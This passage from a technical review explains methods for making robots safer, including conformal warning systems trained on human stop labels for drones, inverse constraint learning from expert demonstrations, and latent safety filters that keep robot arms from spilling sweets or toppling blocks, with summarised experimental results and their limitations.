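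The flights through the gate tested whether the method also works when the robot has only a camera image to judge by. The drone used an early version of a policy that *SOUS VIDE* (Low, Adang and colleagues, 2024) trained entirely in simulation. The simulator represents a real room as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to photographs, and can draw the view from any position at up to 130 images per second. The policy learned by imitating a planner that knew the drone's exact state and mass. *SOUS VIDE* tested the finished version in 105 experiments on a real drone, including tests with gusts of wind and people moving in front of the camera.

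The early version was more useful for testing a warning system because it failed more visibly. The labeller stopped 45 of its 200 flights. Each flight lasted at most nine seconds, so the 200 videos total no more than half an hour. Feldman and colleagues built the warning system from 30 stopped and 100 completed flights chosen at random, tested it on the remaining 15 stopped and 55 completed flights, and repeated this 20 times with new random choices.

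The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four ways of turning an image into a latent state. They differed in how many false alarms they caused and how long they took:

| Representation | False alarms | Time to check one image |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Among the fewest | 4.9 ms |
| Kernel PCA | Among the fewest | 23.8 ms |
| CLIP | More | 3.0 ms |
| Autoencoder | Most | 0.4 ms |

The policy chose an action every 20 milliseconds. On the researchers' computer, kernel PCA was slightly too slow to check an image before every action, so ordinary PCA is the better choice of the two.

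Feldman and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder did badly because it had too little data. It has about 17 million adjustable weights and learned from flights through a single room. If the simulator saved an image for every action, 100 flights would supply 45,000 images, but successive images are nearly identical. A network this large can learn to reproduce familiar views without learning to place similar dangers close together in its latent space. It also trained only on safe flights, so views from above the gate were new to it, and neural networks can respond erratically to unfamiliar images. PCA is more predictable because it is linear, so a small change in the pixels can cause only a small change in the latent state.

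CLIP was trained on an enormous number of pictures, but it learned to match them to captions, and a caption like "a gate in a room" fits the view equally well whether the drone is heading for the opening or the top bar. This is probably why PCA, fitted to a few images of the right room, separated the flights better. With more flights to learn from, the larger models might outperform PCA.

These results are less certain than 20 repetitions might suggest. Each repetition had only 15 stopped flights for testing, so one miss changed the miss rate by almost seven percentage points, and all 20 drew on the same 45 failures. The results also measure agreement with one person's labels. Because the flights were fully simulated, the researchers could have counted how many of the 45 actually missed the gate, but they reported only the labeller's verdicts. No real drone flew with the camera-based warnings.

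### What the drone does after a warning

A drone can respond to a warning by hovering or by handing control to a person, but then it doesn't reach its goal. Feldman and colleagues therefore built a backup controller for the drone with the planner. It returns the drone to a route that has already worked:

1. Before the flight, the software goes through the recorded safe runs and keeps those that never enter the suspected unsafe region.
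2. During the flight, the original planner is in charge as long as its plan stays out of the region. In the simulation each plan covers 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, so the system can notice trouble up to a second ahead.
3. If any planned state lies in the region, the backup controller finds the recorded safe state closest to the drone's present one. It then steers towards that run and follows it, while keeping its own plans outside the region.
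4. The original planner resumes once the drone is close to the recorded run and the moment of predicted danger has passed. It also resumes if 100 steps, or five seconds, go by without this happening.

Because the drone follows the old run only for a while, it can still fly to a goal that the old run never visited.

To keep a plan outside the region, the backup controller must keep each planned state beyond at least one face of every polyhedron in the region. Leaving the choice of face open makes the problem awkward for the planner's optimisation software, so the controller picks one face of each polyhedron in advance. It picks the face that the corresponding state in the previous plan was farthest beyond, and requires the new state to stay beyond it too. This rules out some safe routes, but avoiding 25 polyhedra takes only 25 simple limits for each planned state.

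The researchers compared this controller with three other ways of using the same labels. Two of them kept the original planner and added a penalty for entering the region. The first penalty was so high that the planner treated the region almost as a wall. The second was a tenth as large, so the planner could cut through the region when a detour would be penalized more heavily.

The third came from *Recovery RL* (2020), a method that learns from past data which actions lead to trouble and hands control to a separate recovery policy when the risk is high. Feldman and colleagues trained its risk estimate on the labelled flights and switched to the action with the lowest estimated risk whenever the estimate exceeded ε. With ε = 0.1 and 50 test runs for each method, the collision rates were:

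| Method | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 52% |
| Learned risk estimate | 50% |
| Region as an almost solid obstacle | 32% |
| Region with a lower cost for entering | 30% |
| Backup controller | 14% |

The backup controller clearly did best, but its 14% collision rate is well above 5.2%, the product of ε and the original failure rate. The 5.2% figure is the guaranteed limit on collisions without a warning. It does not cover collisions after a warning, so it would predict the total only if the backup controller never failed. It is also an average over data sets, and these 50 runs all used the same one. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 data sets and 25 runs on each, the backup controller's collision rate came close to the predicted value for the various settings of ε. The other three methods improved little or not at all as ε fell.

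In the first version of the paper, the backup controller collided in 6% of runs and the planner with the forbidden region in 36%. The two versions used different penalties for entering the region, so the second isn't an exact repeat. The methods ranked in the same order both times, but the backup controller's change from 6% to 14% is a reason not to rely much on a rate from one set of 50 runs.

The learned risk estimate did much worse here than its original results suggest. *Recovery RL* found that using the estimate traded off task success against violations better than five earlier methods, in simulation and on a real robot. But there it started with several hundred failures and kept improving through practice, whereas here it had 25 failures and no practice. Feldman and colleagues conjecture that the recovery policy chose actions whose estimated risk was low only because there was no data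 to correct the estimate. The drone then collided while its predicted risk was low. The comparison therefore shows that this method needs more failures than a person is likely to label, but it doesn't show that the method performs poorly when it has enough of them.

### Why forbidding the region moves the collisions

A planner can avoid a region containing about 90% of past errors and still crash in almost a third of its runs. The earlier example of the hall with two pillars shows how. The region around the first pillar ran from 0.98 to 2.02 metres. If the pillar itself extends from 0.9 to 2.1 metres, and we ignore the width of the drone, the region leaves eight centimetres of pillar uncovered on each side. These gaps matter little for the original policy because few of its flights end there.

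Once we forbid the region, a drone that would have flown straight ahead at 1.7 metres takes the shortest detour, to just beyond 2.02, and hits the uncovered edge of the pillar. Every flight that would have hit the right half of the pillar now tends to go to the same place, so a gap that used to account for a few collisions accounts for most of them. In the simulated room, the paths sometimes curved away from the pillars, but the remaining collisions were mostly near the pillars' corners.

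The guarantee doesn't help because it is about the original policy's errors. If a planner never enters the region, all its collisions happen outside it. The distribution shift d, defined earlier, is then at least about 0.9, and the theorem allows a miss rate of 100%. Lowering ε makes the region larger, but the planner then follows the new edge.

The backup controller avoids part of this problem. Until the first warning, the drone flies exactly as it did when the person labelled it, so the flight is still the kind that the warning system learned from. After the warning, the controller steers towards states the drone has already passed through safely, which usually lie some way from the edge of the region. No theorem covers this phase. The controller works only if a recorded safe run is close enough to reach, so someone needs to record safe runs from many parts of the room. When the original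 planner resumes, it starts from a state that the original policy might rarely have reached by itself, so a second warning in the same flight is based on less evidence.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes a different approach to the same difficulty. It deals with a robot whose surroundings react to what it does, so that every change of policy also changes the data. After each change, the method collects new runs and calculates the safety radius q that they support. The radius for the next policy is

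r = q + L × (size of the policy change)

where L limits how much a given change can increase the prediction error. To use this with stop labels, an engineer would need a similar limit on how far a change of policy can move the error states. The pillar example suggests that this could be hard to find, because a planner's route can switch abruptly from one side of an obstacle to the other. The person would also have to label new runs after every change.

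### Thirty flights in a real room

The most realistic test combined human labels with a real drone. The planner already avoided obstacles to some extent, using the balls placed over nearby surfaces. Feldman and colleagues had to start with such a planner because one that ignored obstacles almost always crashed in this room, leaving no safe runs for the backup controller to follow.

One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights between random points on opposite sides of the room and stopped 52 of them. The stopped flights produced a region that covered the table, the lamp, the ladder and the gate. The region also extended in front of each obstacle, on the side from which the drone approached, because the researcher had stopped flights before the drone reached the obstacle. The researchers set ε = 0.096 to aim for a failure rate of about 5% after adding the backup controller.

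The researchers flew the real drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. Each route began at one of two places, by a chair (facing the table) or by the ladder, and led to the left, centre or right of the far side. A pilot brought the drone to the starting point, the planner flew it for 25 seconds, and the pilot landed it. Motion-capture equipment tracked the drone, so it did not have to work out its position from its own camera. A desktop computer planned its flight and sent it commands.

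The flights differed from the original planner's in the ways the labeller had wanted. From the chair to the left-hand goal, the drone climbed higher over the table. On the way to the centre goal, it kept clear of the gate, near which the original planner had got stuck, and went on. From the ladder to the centre goal, it flew around the ladder instead of through it. The project page also shows a route on which no warning occurred and the original planner stayed in control throughout, as it should when a route is already safe.

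The danger score, the conformal p-value, mostly stayed below the warning threshold of 0.096. The new controller kept the score below the threshold on all six routes in simulation, but the score sometimes exceeded it in the real room. The clearest case was one of the five flights from the ladder to the right-hand goal. The score jumped as the drone moved towards the middle of the ladder, but the drone then shifted to the right and didn't fly under the ladder. Feldman and colleagues attribute such differences between simulated and real flights to errors in the estimated position and to the real drone not moving exactly as the model predicts. Simulated flights with the same start and goal were identical, whereas the real flights varied.

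These 30 flights are good evidence that the system can run on a real drone and change its route sensibly. They are weaker evidence that the drone became safer, because the researchers compared them with simulations of the original planner, not with real flights under it. Five repetitions of a route also provide less evidence about new situations than five different routes would.

The bigger gap is that nobody judged the 30 flights as the labeller had judged the original 100. The researchers assessed them by their paths and danger scores. But the score comes from the same region that the backup controller steers around, so a low score mainly confirms that the controller avoided that region. It can't reveal a new kind of behaviour that a person would have stopped. A better test would show real flights by both planners, in random order, to people who had no part in the work and ask them to stop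 any that looked unsafe. Confirming the 5% target with 95% confidence would take 59 flights without a stop, so 30 would be too few even if nobody stopped any of them.

One of the authors gave the labels, both here and in the gate experiment. An author knows how the software will use each stop and is likely to stop similar flights at similar points. The error states then lie close together, which keeps the region small and false alarms rare. A less consistent labeller would probably get a larger region and more interruptions. The guarantee would still hold for that labeller's own stops, provided the inconsistency stayed the same over time, but the system could be much less pleasant to use.

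Finally, nothing in the room moved except the drone. If someone moved the ladder, the system would still keep the drone out of the space where the ladder had been. Feldman and colleagues suggest describing the surroundings from the drone's viewpoint. The software might then learn that flying under any table is unsafe, instead of learning to avoid one table. Their camera-based system is a first step, but they tested it in only one room.

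### Aircraft tests and later work

The same group applied the method to a different machine in a flight-testing study, which Feldman, Harp and colleagues presented in 2025 at a workshop on robot safety under "intangible" specifications. Members of the US Air Force's test pilot school provided the aircraft model.

In the safe example that Feldman, Harp and colleagues show, the danger score stayed at its lowest possible value throughout. A warning in the pillar test had to come a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration reached its limit. That is about the time a person needs to react to a simple signal, so a pilot could barely begin to move the controls before the limit was reached. The simulated pilot didn't react to warnings, and the researchers list modelling that reaction as future work.

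The simulation also made accurate forecasts, on which the warnings depend, easier to produce, because the aircraft followed linear equations with unknown coefficients and the forecasting model was linear too. Real aircraft can behave in strongly nonlinear ways near their limits, where test pilots most need a warning. A fixed acceleration limit supplied the labels, so the study adds evidence about the statistics and the timing of warnings but none about human judgement.

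Other researchers have also set a threshold from failed runs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that handles a bottle and may spill it. For each failed run, the researchers identify the short sequence of actions that led to the spill. They then set the threshold so that the chance of accepting another such sequence is at most a chosen value. When the system rejects a sequence, a fallback controller takes over. Judging actions before the robot carries them out leaves more time to prevent a spill than waiting for a dangerous state, but it requires a model that can predict their effects.

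This is a separate use of the statistics and does not repeat the drone experiments. No other group appears to have tried to repeat them. Repeating the gate experiment with outside labellers would take little effort, since the Stanford researchers have published their code and each labeller would need only about half an hour to watch the flights.

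## What is learned from safe demonstrations instead of failures?

The method of Feldman and colleagues needs at least one run that a labeller has stopped. Inverse constraint learning instead uses runs in which an expert did the task and nothing went wrong. The software computes which behaviour would have earned the most reward and compares it with what the expert did. If the expert repeatedly avoids a shortcut that would have earned more reward, the software infers that the shortcut is unsafe.

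*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. People rarely think to state such a rule because a human helper would take it for granted. An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), samples trajectories that would have met the expert's objective better than the demonstrated one. It treats them all as unsafe because it assumes the expert would otherwise have chosen one of them.

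### Looking for the shortcut

Kim and colleagues use a two-step loop. Here, J(π, f) is the average total of a quantity f over a run of policy π, r is the reward, c is the current guess at the constraint, and π_E is the expert's policy.

1. Train a policy under the current constraint: choose π to maximise J(π, r) while keeping J(π, c) below a small tolerance.
2. Find the constraint that best separates this policy from the expert: choose c to maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

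The second step averages over the policies from all earlier rounds, so the software doesn't forget a shortcut once it has ruled it out.

Suppose a robot crosses this room by moving up, down, left or right one square at a time, and loses a point for every move. The expert knows about the vase, but the software has no information about it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | expert | expert | expert | |
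| B | start | expert | vase | expert | goal |
| C | | | | | |

In the first round there is no constraint, so the trained policy goes straight along row B in four moves, while the expert took six. B3 is the only square on the policy's route that the expert avoided, so the software marks it as unsafe. In the second round the best routes take six moves. If the policy happens to choose the expert's route, the two no longer differ and the loop ends with the right answer. But the policy could just as well go through C2, C3 and C4. The software then marks those squares as unsafe too, although the expert had no objection to them and just had to go one way or the other.

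A second task can correct this mistake. If the expert also walks from C1 to C5 along row C, those squares must be safe, because Kim and colleagues allow only constraints that every demonstration satisfies. They found the same effect with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. When the software learned from one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but when it learned from all ten, it roughly recovered the real walls.

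Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues' condition for doing so requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 60 even in this room of 15 squares. They therefore aim for safe behaviour instead. After enough rounds, their method finds a constraint under which the trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint only slightly more often.

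### What the expert has to provide

The software needs to know the reward. If the expert walked round B3 because the floor there was cold, software that counts only moves would conclude that B3 was dangerous. Most methods also need an expert who is nearly optimal, since a clumsy detour looks the same as a careful one. Kim and colleagues' guarantee still holds for a safe expert who is not optimal, but their software no longer recovered the exact constraint when they added random noise to the expert's actions. Feldman and colleagues' method needs neither a known reward nor a nearly optimal expert, and the labeller doesn't have to know what the robot is trying to maximise.

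Learning from safe demonstrations does not require anyone to see a failure. The policies the software trains during learning do take forbidden shortcuts, but they can do so in a simulator, and no person has to recognise when things go wrong. This makes the approach attractive when failures are rare or upsetting to watch, or when a company has recorded thousands of hours of competent driving and hardly any crashes.

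### Why the result is the backward reachable tube

It would be natural to expect the software to learn where the vase is. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it learns the backward reachable tube instead, the states from which failure is inevitable. Their argument has four steps:

1. A safe expert never enters the tube, because every course from there ends in failure.
2. An expert who avoids only the failure set therefore behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which of the two the expert had in mind.
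3. A policy trained without a constraint, and with some randomness in its actions, visits every state at least occasionally, including those in the tube.
4. If the expert also has some randomness and visits every state outside the tube, the states that only the trained policy visits are exactly the tube.

In the proof, the constraint that best separates the two is

c(s) = log( ρ(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ(s) is how often the trained policy visits state s and ρ_E(s) is how often the expert does. This is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else.

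The last step is the least realistic, because real demonstrations don't visit every safe state, and the software will classify the ones they miss as unsafe. Demonstrations of many different tasks miss fewer safe states. The first step also needs a qualification that is missing from the proof. The tube includes states from which only the worst possible gust would cause a crash, and an expert can pass through those unharmed on a calm day. Demonstrations from calm days may therefore produce a smaller unsafe region than the tube.

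### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. Both cars roll forward at a speed of 0.6 by default. The agile car can change this by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. The same limits apply to their turning rates. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When it faces the obstacle, the agile car can back away at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The sluggish car can back away at only 0.1, so it has to turn aside much earlier.

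The experts were policies trained with full knowledge of the obstacle. They supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The researchers also calculated the true tubes on a grid of eight million states, which was feasible because each state here has only three numbers. The learned regions resembled the true tubes, and the sluggish car's region was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that few demonstrations covered. Adding demonstrations takes a lot of computation because each task requires training a separate policy.

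The experiment also suggests why other researchers assumed they were recovering the failure set. They often tested their methods on agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

### Moving a learned constraint to another robot

A tube is specific to the machine that produced it, whereas a rule about where the trees are would apply to any car. For example, if two robots approach a wall at 10 metres per second, one that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, and one that brakes at half that rate needs 20.

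If the robot with good brakes uses the constraint learned from the other robot, it has to stay 20 metres from the wall at this speed, twice as far as necessary. Qadri and colleagues point out that it might even be unable to do its task under such a constraint.

When the constraint is learned from an agile robot and used on a sluggish one, they find no loss if the first robot was so agile that its tube was just the failure set. If it was only moderately agile, they conclude that the sluggish robot would again become too cautious. This doesn't follow from their assumption that the more agile robot's tube lies inside the sluggish one's. A sluggish robot outside its own tube can stay outside it forever, so it can also stay out of the smaller tube. In the wall example, a planner that looks far enough ahead starts braking at 20 metres under either constraint.

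A warning system doesn't look ahead in this way. If it uses the constraint from the robot with good brakes, it first warns the sluggish robot at 10 metres, when a collision is already certain. For warnings, the dangerous transfer is therefore from an agile robot to a sluggish one.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that are unsafe for all of them. This would remove much of what is specific to each robot. For the two robots above, however, the constraint would still begin 10 metres from the wall, because neither can stop in a shorter distance. Chou and colleagues report that their older method generalises across dynamics. It assumes the robot's dynamics are known and guarantees that what it learns is part of the true constraint, which makes the result safer to transfer but may leave out some hazards.

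### Do stop labels depend on the robot's agility?

None of this work is about stop labels, but it suggests what a region learned from them might depend on. A cautious labeller also marks states before the failure, and Feldman and colleagues note that the learned region will reflect the labeller's caution. If the labeller stops a run when a crash seems hard to avoid, the region should depend on how quickly the robot can brake and turn, and on how well the labeller predicts this. Nobody appears to have tested this inference directly. The region would still differ from the tube because it covers only states where this particular policy gets into trouble.

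The closest evidence comes from *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, which assumes that supervisors work out a safe set from their own, possibly mistaken, idea of how the robot moves. Participants drove a simulated car for a minute, then watched it head for obstacles and chose when to step in. In 397 of 440 interventions, the car could still have avoided the obstacle. One participant stepped in as if the car could turn only three quarters as fast as it actually could. Participants also differed in style, and five of the eleven whose results the researchers plotted preferred wide, early turns.

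When simulated robots then kept within each person's estimated safe set, needless interventions fell from 12.5 to 7.3 per trial. Treating every obstacle as twice its size reduced them further, to 4.7, so the personal model was not the most effective way to reassure people. The robots' agility did not vary, so the study can't show whether interventions change with it.

People seem to take a vehicle's abilities into account when they drive it themselves. Marti, Morice and Montagne (2015), in *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection results from choice between affordances*, put 30 drivers in a simulator and asked them to cross a junction ahead of an oncoming car if they judged it safe. The drivers' cars all accelerated equally, but one group's braked at 5 m/s², another's at 10 m/s², and the third's stopped instantly. After practice, the groups crossed at different rates,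 although their chances of getting across in time were the same.

An experiment with stop labels could use the same design. Two groups of labellers would first practise with different drones, one that brakes at 4 metres per second squared and one that brakes at 1. Both groups would then watch identical clips of a drone flying towards a wall at two metres per second. From that speed, the practice drones need half a metre and two metres to stop, respectively. If labellers allow for agility, the second group should stop the clips about 1.5 metres farther from the wall. If both groups stop at the same distance, the labels probably reflect a fixed idea of how much clearance looks right. Researchers could also secretly change the drone's brakes between sessions to test whether the labels depend on the drone's actual braking or the labeller's outdated belief about it. If agility matters, a heavier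 payload would be a reason to collect new labels even when the policy stays the same.

### How well current methods recover constraints

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) measured recovery directly in four simulated mazes. Their software learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed sequence would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, the software treats it as unsafe.

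They scored each method by dividing the area where the predicted and true unsafe regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods, even though the earlier methods also received runs that might break the constraint. A robot that planned its route with the new method's maps spent 4 to 9% of the time violating the constraint, compared with 14 to 21% for the better of the earlier methods. Even with the true map, the robot spent up to 6% of the time in violation because it cut corners.

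The overlap score is measured only for a robot at rest. In these mazes a robot at rest can stay where it is, so its tube is just the obstacle. A high score therefore doesn't show that the method finds the larger region that matters when the robot is moving fast.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, come closer to comparing demonstrations with labels. They trained a safety filter, a component that overrides dangerous actions, on simulated runs, once with states labelled by a constraint learned from safe demonstrations and once with the true labels. On two simple systems, the difference in collisions was small or absent. A simulated car collided in 1.8% of runs with the learned labels and 0.3% with the true ones, and a simulated quadcopter collided in 17.1% and 1.5%. A slower training procedure reduced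 the quadcopter's rate with learned labels to 9.3%. Direct labels therefore seem to help more when the dynamics are harder. For the car and the quadcopter, however, the "true" labels came from the same trained neural network that had kept the expert safe. That network labelled every state, which provides far more labels than a person does by stopping a run.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that learns from human demonstrations. SafeQIL estimates whether each state resembles those in the demonstrations. When a state doesn't, the software limits its estimate of future reward from that state, which gives the robot less reason to take unfamiliar shortcuts. Because SafeQIL doesn't produce an explicit constraint, the results measure how often the robot breaks the rules, not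 how well the software has recovered them.

The SafeQIL paper compares SafeQIL with two earlier methods on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations recorded by keyboard for each task. ICRL learns one explicit constraint, and VICRL estimates a range of plausible ones. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the reward in brackets. For ICRL, it shows the result from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

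| Task | No safety training | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 (27.5) | 43 (−0.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within a boundary | 392 (58.8) | 34 (8.2) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 146 (−15.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 245 (1.5) | 179 (1.2) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

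SafeQIL had a lower cost than ICRL on every task. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's results, VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although they describe SafeQIL as consistently safer. VICRL usually did much worse at the task itself when its cost was lower. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across three training runs exceeded the average cost. None of the methods came close to the people, who never broke a rule and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks.

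When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times the original 40 demonstrations, nearly every method tended to lose reward or become less safe. They suspect the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, leading to conflicting actions in similar situations. A labeller who works over several days could become inconsistent in the same way.

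## Can a robot work out what leads to a labelled failure?

A labeller who stops a run has to predict that it will go wrong, which is harder than recognising a failure that has already happened, such as sweets lying on a table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore ask people to label only visible failures, and software works out which earlier states lead to them. In their main example, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets. If the arm grips the closed end and pulls up sharply, the sweets will fall out even if it then slows down or turns the bag. A formula to predict this would have to describe how the gripper, the soft bag and the loose sweets affect each other.

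### A model of what happens next

The system, called a latent safety filter, starts with a world model, which is a neural network that learns from recordings how the robot's actions change its camera images. One part of it, the encoder, turns the current images into a latent state z. Another part predicts the next latent state from z and an action. This training needs no labels, because each recording already shows what happened next. But the recordings must be varied and include some failures, because a model trained only on careful lifts has no basis for predicting the result of a sharp pull.

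The labels train a classifier ℓ(z), which is positive if no failure is visible and negative if one is. It does the same job as the written function h for the race car. The software then computes a safety value V for every latent state:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

A state is therefore only as safe as the worse of its present condition and the best future the robot can still reach from it. If V is negative, the state is in the backward reachable tube, at least according to the world model.

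Suppose lifting the bag involves five states, and the arm can either keep lifting or ease off. The person labels state 5 as a failure, so ℓ is −1 there and 1 everywhere else.

| State | Lifting leads to | Easing off leads to | ℓ | V after round 1 | V after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bag gripped, resting on the table | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Closed end slightly raised | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
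| 3. Sweets sliding towards the opening | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4. Sweets falling | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5. Sweets on the table | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

V starts equal to ℓ. In the first round, both actions in state 4 lead to state 5, so V for state 4 drops to min{1, −1} = −1. In the second round, the same happens to state 3. State 2 keeps its value of 1 because the arm can still ease off and return to state 1. A third round changes nothing. The person labelled only the spill, but the final values also mark states 3 and 4 as states from which it is inevitable.

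Giving all five states a value of −1 would also satisfy the formula. Nakamura and colleagues rule out such false solutions with a discount γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

In the textbook version of the filter, a safety policy takes over when V falls below zero and chooses the action with the highest V. In the example, this would happen in state 3, which is too late. The researchers' filter instead uses the world model to predict the next state under the proposed action, and the safety policy takes over if V there is no higher than a small positive threshold. In state 2, this filter would reject the lift and ease off.

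Real latent states are too large for a table like this, with 544 numbers each in the car simulation below. A neural network therefore estimates V by reinforcement learning, training on the world model's predictions instead of the real robot. The robot spills no more sweets during this training, but errors in the world model, the classifier or the learned V can make the filter wrong. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation therefore has no formal guarantee.

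### A car, two blocks and a bag of sweets

They tested the filter on three tasks, and a person supplied the labels in only one of them:

| Task | Source of the labels | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a car around an obstacle | Simulator | Every image from 2,000 runs |
| Lift a block without toppling its neighbours | Simulator | 200 demonstrations and the policy's own practice runs |
| Pick up an open bag of sweets | Lead author | 1,300 runs, with the start of any spill marked |

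The car task is simple enough to compute the true tube for comparison. Using camera images and the car's heading, the filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a version that knew the car's exact position and how it moves. Of 250 starting states from which a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it from 240 and the better-informed policy from 246. The filter did worse when the recordings contained no right turns, treating a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

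In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch, push and tilt but not knock over. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the number with a toppled block from 18 (36%) to 10 (20%), and all other runs ended in a safe lift. With so few failures, the size of the improvement is uncertain. With a competing filter, which estimates the risk of failure, a block fell in 28% of runs at one setting. A stricter setting reduced this to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

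For the real bag, the researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. The lead author labelled them in about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per run. To test the filter, the team deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and three of those spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

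The same filter also corrected a person steering the arm by remote control, because V depends on the best action available, whoever proposes the actions. A region learned from stop labels lacks this advantage, since it describes where one particular policy gets into trouble. V does depend on how the bag behaves, though. The filter still worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bag in the recordings.

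### Smoother corrections and new constraints

In the five-state example, V is 1 in the first two states, although state 2 is only one step from an inevitable spill. With yes-or-no labels, the filter therefore tends to do nothing until the last moment and then take over completely. This can prevent a spill but leave the bag on the table. A labeller could instead score how close each image is to failure, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is much harder than saying whether a failure is visible.

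They instead train the classifier on the same labels but penalise sudden changes in its score between safe and failed latent states. If the scores for the five states were 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the recursion would give 4, 3, −1, −1 and −1, so state 2 would already have a lower value than state 1. Their filter, LatentCBF, then searches for the action closest to the robot's own choice that keeps at least a set share, such as 85%, of the safety value the safest action would keep. They also train V partly on the task policy's actions, because a V trained only on cautious actions is inaccurate for other actions.

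They tested this on the bag of sweets, with 20 runs from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Sudden switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All the remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

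All these filters use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change that definition with a single image. A robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table, and the image shows chocolates where they must not go. The software treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent state exceeds a conformal threshold. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the same V can later be used for many constraints. In a test with 30 recorded sweeps, fewer than 2% of the states fell inside the forbidden region.

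Changing the constraint takes only one image, but preparing the method takes far more labelled data. The world model's latent states did not measure similarity well, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network on the chocolates' positions in 300 labelled runs and used 4,000 more labelled images to set the threshold. The method also works only for images like those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a written constraint instead of an image. Its filter reduced violations and worked to some extent for constraints it was not trained on.

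### Dangers the model misses

A filter that relies on a camera can miss a danger that the camera doesn't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* shows this with a pan of wax on a hotplate, which the robot must lift before the wax passes 72°C. A thermal camera supplied the failure labels. A filter that could use both the thermal camera and an ordinary one lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The second filter did intervene, often well before the limit, but its safety policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help. The researchers then trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, though often earlier than necessary.

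The robot that might spill rice from an opaque bottle had a camera that could see a spill but not whether the bottle was full. Just before more than half of 50 spills, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20%. The model with a touch sensor did this only once. The researchers then used the 50 spills to set a conformal threshold that should let through about 12% of movements that lead to a spill. With this threshold, both versions spilled rice in 14% of runs with a full bottle, close to the target. But the camera-only version had less information, so it had to be much more cautious to achieve this. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, it blocked 82% of attempts, while the version with touch blocked 40%.

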